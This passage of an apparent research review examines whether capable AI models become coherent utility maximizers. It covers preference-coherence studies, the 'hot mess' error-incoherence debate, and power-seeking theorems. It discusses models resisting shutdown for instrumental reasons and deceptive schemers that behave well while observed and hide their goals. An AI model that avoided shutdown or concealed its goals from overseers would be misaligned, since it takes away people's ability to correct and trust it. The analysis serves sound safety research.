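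Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, both when the odds were stated and when the model had to estimate them itself, as for an election. When models estimated the odds, the correlation between MMLU score and the size of the error was −0.68. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, compared with 100% for a perfect maximizer.

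One result from the same study seems to suggest the opposite. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. Larger models' choices fitted exponential discounting less well and hyperbolic discounting better. Exponential discounting uses a fixed discount factor, like the coffee robot's. Hyperbolic discounting divides value by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k is a constant, which can make an agent reverse its own plans.

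With k at 0.25 per month, $110 in a month is worth $88 today, so the agent would rather have $100 now. A year in advance, the $100 is worth $25.00 and the $110 a month later is worth $25.88, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. It changes its mind when the year is up, and a trader could charge it for both decisions. Mazeika and colleagues emphasize instead that the hyperbolic curve gives the distant future more weight. They offered only choices between money now and money later, so they didn't observe a reversal directly.

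### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Testing a model on a fixed list of outcomes doesn't show how it would treat slightly different ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by varying outcomes from the same list. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote three worse and three better versions of each original outcome, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. For instance, a ladder about receiving a generator might run from one that barely works to an excellent one.

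Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision. Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged all 146. A ladder passed if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher rung in at least 95% of direct comparisons, sorted the shuffled rungs into the intended order and raised no strong objection to the steps between them. This left 100 ladders.

The researchers compared every rung with 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder, using 20 trials for each pair, half in each order. Each combination of a ladder and a statement produces a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A better generator should not lose to a pet parrot more often than a worse generator does. A curve therefore passes the test, called strict monotonicity, if

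p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

where p₁ is the win rate of the worst rung and p₇ that of the best. A ladder with win rates of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 passes. If the fifth value is 0.40 instead of 0.60, the curve fails, because the fifth rung now wins less often than the fourth. A model's score is the percentage of its curves that pass.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
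|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | not available |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model scored highest both with and without reasoning, which means working through the question in writing before answering. The smallest model with reasoning outscored the largest without it. Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and weaker model, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 standard did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't appear to emerge from capability.

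When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. The highest rate in the study was 99.4%, from GPT-5.4 standard with reasoning. A failed curve therefore usually conflicts with the model's own ranking of the rungs as well as the researchers'.

### Dips and flat curves

Strict monotonicity is a harsh test for curves that rise, though it is lenient for other curves. Each trial changes a win rate by 0.05, so changing one of a curve's 140 answers can be enough to make it fail. The curve must also avoid a fall at all six steps. If a fall were equally likely at every step and the steps were independent, the study's average score of 59.5% would correspond to a fall at only about 8% of steps. The rate would be about 20% for GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning and 4% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

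To measure the dips, the researchers used isotonic regression, which finds the steadily ordered curve closest to the observed one. The fit (R²) averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect, so most curves were close to being in order. The clearest example of nearly ordered curves failing the test is GLM-4.5 Base, a model that had been through only the first stage of training. Its fit was 0.96, but just 10.1% of its curves passed. The researchers scored this model from the probabilities it gave to each answer instead of counting answers, so two rungs could hardly ever tie, which probably explains much of its low pass rate.

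A flat curve passes because the test allows ties. Sometimes it should pass, since a model that prefers ending a famine to owning any generator should give seven zeros. But a model that ignored the generator's quality would also pass. Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves passed, but a statistical test found a reliable trend in only 58.0% of all its curves, so at least 22% passed with no detectable trend. GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning showed the opposite pattern, since 86.1% of its curves had a reliable trend but only 25.3% passed. Ranking models by strict monotonicity therefore partly ranks them by how flat their curves are.

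Flat curves also matter for the debate about incomplete preferences. For Thornley, the sign of a preferential gap is that slightly improving one option doesn't settle the choice. A ladder tests something close to this, and a gap would probably show up as a flat curve near 50%. Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were near 0 or 1, which suggests that such gaps were uncommon, at least under forced choice.

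The benefit of reasoning is also less clear than the scores suggest. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the share of curves that passed but lowered the share with a reliable trend, from 77.2% to 66.3% in the standard model. Some of the gain may therefore come from flatter curves. In GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning lowered the monotonicity score itself by almost nine points.

Comparisons by size are also hard to interpret because developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them to imitate the outputs of a larger one. A small model may then have preferences that it would not have developed on its own. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation itself makes preferences more coherent, which could explain why GPT-5.4 mini outscored the standard model. Testing this would require training models of several sizes on the same data without distillation.

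Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning, models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species and 39% on ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. This is plausible, but the first subject had only four ladders and the second only three, so a few unusual ones could account for the difference.

### How both results can be right

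Suppose the fixed list contains an ordinary generator and a pet parrot, and a model prefers the generator. A utility function that gives the generator 2 and the parrot 1 fits this choice perfectly. Researchers then add a better generator, which the model prefers to the ordinary one. But the model prefers the parrot to the better generator. Its preferences now form a cycle that no analysis of the original list could have found.

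Mazeika and colleagues measured how well a utility function fits language models' choices among a fixed list of outcomes. That fit can improve with scale even if the models' preferences still fail to extend to new outcomes. Many preference cycles could also remain within the list, which contains about 20.7 million triples of outcomes, so even a 1% cycle rate would mean about 207,000 cycles.

The two studies also covered different ranges of capability. The 23 models in the first ran from weak to strong on MMLU, while most in the second were recent and fairly capable. A trend that is clear over a wide range can be invisible within part of it, especially when the models' training also differs.

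*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether one utility function correctly describes a model's preferences even over a fixed list of options. It uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, under which a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 65% would break the condition without creating a cycle. Every model broke the condition on every dataset, by more than a single ranking with the same random noise on every option could explain.

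These violations are compatible with the Thurstonian fit, because Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own spread, and a model with unequal spreads can also violate the condition. Take three outcomes with means of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The formula gives 92% for the first over the second and 63% for the second over the third, but only 74% for the first over the third. The violations do show that a simple ranking plus uniform noise doesn't accurately describe the preferences of either larger or smaller models.

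### Choices with consequences

The choices so far were hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked which of two Quora questions to answer. In another, it picked between two pieces of professional work from the GDPval benchmark and started on its choice. The paper measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and the models scored from 12 to 57.

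On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation came from position bias. The researchers showed the options in random order, so a model that always took the first one would in effect choose at random and have cycles in a quarter of triples. Without the most biased models, the Quora correlation was −0.60 across 14 models. On the professional tasks it was only −0.25 across 13 models, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

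Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is the right choice for a trader who wants to exploit the model, but the filtered figures seem more useful for predicting more capable systems. If much of the trend comes from weak models that favour options in one position, it is little help in predicting what happens once models stop doing this.

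### Portfolios and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with stated returns and risks. The models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, all 12 models consistently favoured it, and preference cycles were rare in most of them.

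They did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the odds of choosing one portfolio over another stay the same when the menu gains a third that is worse than both. This condition differs from the independence axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Three pairs of models differ mainly in size. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

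| Smaller and larger model | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.920 and 0.763 |
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 0.957 and 0.983 | 0.644 and 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.586 and 0.301 |

In every pair, the larger model did at least as well on transitivity but worse on irrelevant alternatives. However, the score for irrelevant alternatives depends on how strongly a model reacts to any change. The score is 2 / (1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds. One extra percentage point of return shifts the log-odds by 0.039 in the smaller Llama model and 0.162 in the larger one, so a disturbance equivalent to the same amount of return lowers the larger model's score more.

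Dividing D by this sensitivity expresses the disturbance in percentage points of return. The results are only rough, because they are worked out backwards from the average scores, but they change how the models compare. The irrelevant option disturbed the smaller Llama by about 4.1 points and the larger by 3.0. For Qwen the figures are 2.4 and 2.6, and for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o they are 1.8 and 4.5. By this measure, the larger Llama is more stable than the smaller one, the two Qwen models are about the same, and GPT-4o is less stable than GPT-4o mini.

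Training can matter more than size. Buchanan and Foster also tested whether models treat two identical portfolios alike, and Llama 3.1 scored 0.836 with 8 billion parameters and 0.269 with 70 billion. After they trained the smaller model further to follow a chosen attitude to risk, its score rose to about 0.99.

### Bets against a model's forecasts

Coherence also covers beliefs, which researchers can test with bets. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next-day return. They asked each question in a separate session, then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

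In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 on a standardized scale, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. A trader who buys a one-dollar ticket on each of the narrower ranges and sells one on the wider range makes 3.3 cents whatever happens, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked across the three tickets.

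The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is expected, because for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better however events turn out.

Andrews and Sarkar report no trend in preference coherence by model size, and general capability doesn't seem to determine how models rank on coherence. GPT-OSS-120B had the most coherent preferences in a group that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both much stronger models overall. On the capability index that Wang and colleagues used, GPT-OSS-120B scored 24, less than half the score of the best models in their study.

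How the researchers asked for the probabilities greatly affected coherence. When GPT-OSS-120B gave all 14 probabilities in one answer, its incoherence almost vanished. This fits the expectation that training would improve consistency less between separate conversations than within one. Irrelevant remarks made the forecasts less coherent. The most harmful, a note that the requester's gut feeling was around 70%, increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs. Incoherence also rose for events that linked two stocks or several days, as one would expect if consistency is harder to maintain when there are more relations to satisfy.

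### A graded trend without a bound

Of the four forms of claim, these results best fit a graded property. Coherence is not capability-invariant, since every study found violations and their frequency varied widely between models. The closest to an invariant is the preference for higher return with lower risk. All 12 models in the portfolio study shared it, but the comparison was easy and the smallest of the open models had 8 billion parameters. There is also no good evidence of a threshold at which models become coherent. Mazeika and colleagues describe value systems as emerging with scale, but their measurements change gradually.

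The trend is clearest for cycles among fixed options, especially when the comparison includes weak models. It is weak or absent for varied outcomes and irrelevant alternatives, and it may be reversed for time discounting. None of the studies gives a bound for calculating a system's incoherence from its capability. The measured trend is also hard to extend to stronger systems because Mazeika and colleagues plotted it against MMLU scores, and many recent models already score near the top of that scale, as Wang and colleagues point out.

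The ladder results don't cover choices about shutdown either. Ajayi and colleagues left out the outcomes about self-preservation and power-seeking because the original list already varied them by degree. A model's score on generators or public policy is weak evidence about how consistently it would choose between staying on and being switched off.

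## Whether more capable models make less random errors

Yudkowsky argues that optimization makes AI systems more coherent. If so, very capable systems should fail mostly by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured the opposite, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

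His reasons were informal. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. When language models misbehave, they rarely pursue another clear goal, and a small change to the prompt or the random seed can change what they do. Maximizing a single utility function is also a very strict constraint, and he expected it to be harder to meet in more complex systems.

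To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Without knowing his hypothesis, five members of the group ranked the whole list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence. Those ranking coherence judged how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimizing a single fixed utility function, how well it fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess". Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

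Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and its results are the raters' opinions. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. People may also find it harder to recognize the plans of smarter creatures. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because its goals are less obvious.

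He also noted that an agent could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. Suppose effectiveness is capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent uses coherently. An agent that uses 80% of its 10 units of capability coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one that uses 30% of its 100 units coherently has an effectiveness of 30.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

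Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average output is from the right answer, and variance is how much its outputs differ from one attempt to the next:

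error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose someone who knows their exact weight steps on a bathroom scale many times. The scale reads 0.3 kg too high on average, so its squared bias is 0.09, and its readings have a variance of 0.03. Variance makes up 0.03 / 0.12 = 25% of the error. A second scale reads 0.1 kg too high on average, so its squared bias is 0.01, and its readings have a variance of 0.02. Variance now makes up 0.02 / 0.03 = 67% of the error. The second scale is more accurate and steadier, but it scores as more incoherent because variance makes up a larger share of its error.

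A score of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction. The score doesn't measure how large or frequent the errors are.

For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

bias² = D(correct answer ‖ average output)

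variance = average of D(average output ‖ each output)

Hägele and colleagues then divided the total variance over all questions by the total error, so questions with larger errors count for more. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model repeatedly, but they kept each model fixed and varied the random seed and, on some tests, the example questions in the prompt.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

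The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The team did the research in the summer of 2025, when these models were current, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

Each model answered every question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, at least 30 times. The researchers sorted the questions by how long the model reasoned about them on average and divided them into equal groups. For every model, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence and the rate at which it rose with reasoning length were nearly the same at every size, although the larger models got more questions right.

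Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy.

Another critic on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, argues that this comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the four options, while a long one can be made to support any of them. If so, longer answers would vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering, and the correlation would reveal little about the models.

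In programming, too, attempts with more actions had more varied failures. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, each model made 30 attempts at each of 500 tasks, and the researchers recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. Of the models tested, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence overall but the steepest increase as the number of actions grew.

The team also asked models about AI risk, including whether they would accept being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers to one such question on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a capable model can lack a settled answer about its own shutdown. Variance also generally rose with reasoning length when they removed the answer options and compared the meaning of the models' free responses.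 The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence because the researchers left out question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, though they didn't test a mechanism. This can't fully explain why variance's share of the error would rise with length, because bias builds up too, and faster than variance when errors add together. Suppose a walking robot drifts 0.1 cm to the left on every step, and each step also has a random sideways error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. After n steps, the squared bias is 0.01n² and the variance is n. Variance makes up 99% of the squared error after one step, 50% after 100 steps and 1% after 10,000. Something else must make the share rise, such as early random choices sending later reasoning down different paths.

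*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) suggests that most of the link between length and randomness comes from models losing track of information they read much earlier. The other two failure modes are not looking for available information and having poorly calibrated values. The post proposes testing the memory explanation by repeating the relevant information just before the model decides and seeing whether the failure disappears. If it usually does, better memory could weaken the link, and the trend in 2025 models would be a poor guide to later ones.

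Developers can already reduce the variance in some ways. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini, the variance of an average of E answers fell in proportion to 1/E, while the bias stayed the same. By the same rule, averaging four readings from the better bathroom scale would cut its variance from 0.02 to 0.005 and its error-incoherence from 67% to 33%. Averaging is harder for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

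### Model size and question difficulty

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Results were similar on GPQA and for Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

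The trend on hard questions arises because bias falls faster than variance. Suppose bias² is 1/N and variance is 1/√N, where N is a model's size relative to the smallest one. At N = 1, each is 1, so variance makes up half the error. At N = 10,000, bias² is 0.0001 and variance is 0.01. Variance then makes up 99% of the error, but total error has fallen from 2 to about 0.01.

Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with size in small models that Hägele and colleagues trained themselves. A hand-coded optimizer moved a point through four dimensions towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface, which curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. They recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained neural networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate its steps. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.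 Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This experiment is further from the original question than it looks. The networks always chose the most likely next symbol, so each would follow the same path if it started again from the same point. The variance is therefore between starting points, whereas in the language model experiments it is between attempts at the same task. A perfect copy of the hand-coded optimizer should also score close to 100%, because the optimizer's steps have a fixed length. It can't settle exactly at the bottom, so its final positions should scatter evenly around that point.

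### How accuracy changes the score

The score also depends on accuracy in a way that complicates comparisons between models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) re-examined the measure for cases where a model answers with a single letter. The average output is then a kind of geometric mean, which gives almost all its weight to the most common answer. For one question, the score is approximately

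error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − c)

where m is the fraction of attempts that give the most common answer and c is the fraction that give the correct one. If the most common answer is correct, m equals c and the score is about 100%, however rarely the model gives a different answer. A model that is right 29 times out of 30 therefore scores about 100% on that question. A model that gives the same wrong answer 29 times and the right answer once scores about 3%.

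Hägele and colleagues found similar trends when they used squared error instead, but that version has a related problem. If there are only two options and the model picks one each time, its score on a question equals the share of its answers that are right.

Questions that a model always gets wrong lower its score, which is the share of its total error that comes from variance. Suppose a weak model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 out of 100 questions and is right 80% of the time on the other 60. If each question's error is the fraction of wrong attempts, the variance is 60 × 0.2 = 12 and the total error is 40 + 12 = 52, so the score is 12/52, or 23%. A stronger model always fails 5 questions and is right 90% of the time on the other 95. Its variance is 9.5 and its total error is 14.5, so its score is 66%. The stronger model's score is almost three times as high, even though it varies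 less on the questions it can usually solve.

On easy questions, the same arithmetic can lower the score. If two questions out of 100 have mistakes in the answer key, a good model will be marked wrong on them every time. A model that is right 80% of the time on the other 98 scores 91%, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 33%. Improving accuracy could therefore by itself produce the Qwen3 pattern, in which scores fall on easy questions and rise on hard ones. The result for reasoning length is less vulnerable to this, because the main GPQA results for Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models used stated probabilities instead of single letters, and the comparison within questions kept accuracy about the same.

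### From test errors to industrial accidents

In the experiments, models' errors varied more between attempts when the models reasoned or acted for longer, while model size had no consistent effect. Hägele and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion, predicting in the abstract that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. In the accompanying blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

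RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this conclusion relies on using "incoherence" in two senses. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is bad at pursuing goals. Under the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, although it almost never fails, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the abstract emphasizes the wrong results on model size, since Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups and rose only slightly in the hardest.

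One of the paper's authors replied that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team later changed the word to "error-incoherence" and softened the blog post. A line that had read "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" now refers only to the coherence of errors. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

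He defended the paper by pointing out that two of its three settings for comparing intelligence with error-incoherence showed a clear positive relationship. But those two, the survey of opinions and the small trained optimizers, didn't measure how a language model's errors vary between attempts. He also argued that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but do little to control how that error divides into bias and variance, so better performance on long tasks doesn't show what kind of errors will remain. This is a fair reply to critics who cite progress on long tasks as proof that errors will become more systematic.

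RobertM's other main complaint is that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning models that behave well under observation while secretly pursuing another goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would count as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That is true once the schemer acts on its goal. But during testing it would give the answers its developers want, so its hidden goal would add nothing to its measured bias, and any errors it did make could be entirely random.

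Bias is also weak evidence that a model has the wrong goal. A model that shares a common misconception about physics may give the same wrong answer every time while trying to answer correctly. RobertM similarly argues that the small trained optimizers missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it.

David Johnston, commenting on the post, gives the best argument that the measurements bear on misalignment. Some researchers expect an AI's general abilities to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong goal, like the well-known game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Failures of this kind should be consistent, so highly varied failures are some evidence against this account. Johnston thinks a fair summary would call the evidence extremely weak, which seems right given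 how much the score depends on accuracy.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state determines what can follow, and that almost no dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. RobertM replies that almost none produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably creates models that do. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this and says his point is that every such property takes work to instil. But the argument then gives no reason to expect coherence to lag behind the other properties developers train for.

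### Relative and absolute coherence

Much of the disagreement comes from how people use the word "coherence". A commenter on RobertM's post proposes two terms. *Relative coherence* is how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. *Absolute coherence* is the ability to put many things together in pursuit of something.

An agent's relative coherence can fall as it becomes more capable. An infant has only a few actions, such as crying and sucking, and uses nearly all of them to get food and sleep. An adult has far more abilities and projects, but many of them don't fit together well. The adult therefore has lower relative coherence, but can do things no infant can, such as organize a house move. One commenter similarly thinks Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do much more.

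This may explain the survey results. Two of the three phrasings that Sohl-Dickstein gave his raters suggest an agent with one simple purpose, and another commenter points out that a thermostat fits that description better than Google does. The raters may have been right that smarter entities waste more of their potential, but relative coherence doesn't determine how dangerous an agent is. An agent that is much more capable than another can overpower it while still working partly against itself, and may gain more by using its existing abilities than by coordinating them better.

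Hägele and colleagues' score compares separate attempts at one task. It measures neither kind of coherence, because both concern how an agent's parts and actions work together. Long tasks test absolute coherence more directly, because an agent can complete them only if its many steps work toward the same goal.

### Random errors and the ideal optimizer

The score also doesn't measure coherence as the axioms of decision theory define it. An agent with cyclic preferences that makes the same losing trades every time has an error-incoherence of 0. Andrews and Sarkar observed something similar in a language model. Its forecasts hardly changed between runs, but a trader could still use them to make a guaranteed profit.

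An agent's choices can also vary a lot without being errors. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose each move at random with equal probability. An expected utility maximizer can play this way, but if researchers scored its choices against one fixed "correct" move, they would record high variance.

The hot mess results therefore don't refute the claim that agents approach expected utility maximization as they become more capable. If the claim is true, total error should shrink, as it did with model size in these experiments. The share of error due to variance can rise or fall while bias and variance both approach zero. The results do count against the simpler view that every gain in capability also makes the remaining errors more systematic. Error-incoherence has no consistent direction as capability rises, so it isn't even a graded property, which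 would need a known trend.

The experiments also leave out models trained towards the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues believe this was rarely a problem in their tasks, since each had a well-defined target. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. Greater capability can bring the model closer to its training objective and reduce the variance, but it doesn't correct the objective. If a badly chosen objective contributes a constant squared bias of 0.01 and the variance falls from 0.02 to 0.0001, error-incoherence drops from 67% to 1%. Hägele and colleagues expect this kind of bias to dominate in very capable models, which would then fail consistently because they had learned what their developers trained them to do.

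## Power-seeking theorems for optimal and suboptimal agents

A model that consistently pursues the wrong objective is less dangerous if people can switch it off. According to the instrumental-convergence thesis, which Omohundro argued for in 2008, most capable agents would try to stop people from switching them off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. He argued that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

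Neither part specifies how wide the range is or how intelligent the agents must be. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a precise version for perfect planners. They fixed an environment, modelled as a Markov decision process, and asked which moves are optimal for most reward functions, where a reward function assigns a reward to every state.

### Power as average success

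Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they imagine an agent that starts there and plans perfectly for each of many reward functions, and they average the results:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of (V*(s) − R(s))

Here γ is the discount factor, V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

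For example, a robot might have to choose between shutting down for good and entering a corridor that leads to three rooms, where it must pick one and stay for good. If the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw, and the corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged. If all of them rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that holds whatever distribution of reward functions one starts from.

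### Counting rearrangements

Rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the shutdown state and the three rooms in 24 ways. A very patient robot cares only about where it ends up, so it heads for the state worth 10. That state is shutdown in 6 of the arrangements and a room in the other 18. Swapping shutdown's reward with each room's separately turns any arrangement that favours shutdown into three that favour staying on.

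The same count works for any four different rewards, so shutdown is optimal in a quarter of the arrangements. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every order is equally likely, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/4.

Turner and colleagues' proof generalizes this argument. They say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements support the claim as oppose it. Their first theorem compares the futures that two moves leave open. If one set of futures contains a relabelled copy of the other, the move with the larger set is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the other move. The theorem holds at every discount factor, but few environments have the symmetry it requires.

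A second theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. It compares only the places where the agent could end up, so it applies much more widely, including to the robot. Such agents tend not to settle in any particular state. An agent can pass through most states without settling there, but it can't leave the shutdown state, so the only way not to settle there is to avoid entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, going left into a ghost ends the game, while going right leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, although few resemble the game's actual score.

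Patience matters here, as it did for the coffee robot. With a discount factor of 0, the robot compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the corridor and ignores the rooms. Each is equally likely to be higher, so a perfect but completely impatient planner shuts down half the time.

Even under these definitions, optimal agents don't always take the move that leads to the most power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one first move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions because the first is a less direct route to reward.

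"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also states the limits of its theorems. They apply only to finite environments that the agent can observe fully. Real tasks are seldom fully observable, trained agents rarely act optimally, and designers don't choose reward functions at random.

### Imperfect planners

A simple illustration shows what weaker planning might do to the result. Suppose the patient robot plans correctly with probability q, and otherwise picks between its two first moves at random. Then

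P(avoids shutdown) = 0.75q + 0.5(1 − q)

The robot avoids shutdown with probability 50% if it never plans correctly, 60% if q is 0.4 and 75% if it plans perfectly. If the corridor led to 99 rooms instead of three, the probability would be about 70% when q is 0.4 and 99% for a perfect planner. In this model, avoiding shutdown is a graded property, and the effect of better planning grows with the number of things the robot could do if it stayed on.

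The trend depends on what the robot does when its planning fails. If it does nothing, and doing nothing leaves it running, it avoids shutdown with probability 0.75q + (1 − q). This falls from 100% to 75% as planning improves, because only a good planner notices when shutdown would serve its goals. If it does nothing but must act to stay on, because someone is about to press the switch, the probability is 0.75q, which rises from zero to 75%. All three formulas give 75% for a perfect planner. The theorem therefore determines that endpoint, but not whether the probability rises or falls as planning improves.

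Capability can also change which states give an agent power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a left and a right branch, each with astronomically many actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

A perfect planner can reach three destinations by going right and only two by going left, so going right gives it more power. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two special actions needed to reach all three. It can reach only one destination on the right, so going left gives it more power. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be strange to conclude that everyone who buys a ticket has the power to win. Someone who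 had only watched weak agents seek power by going left would wrongly predict that a perfect planner would go left too.

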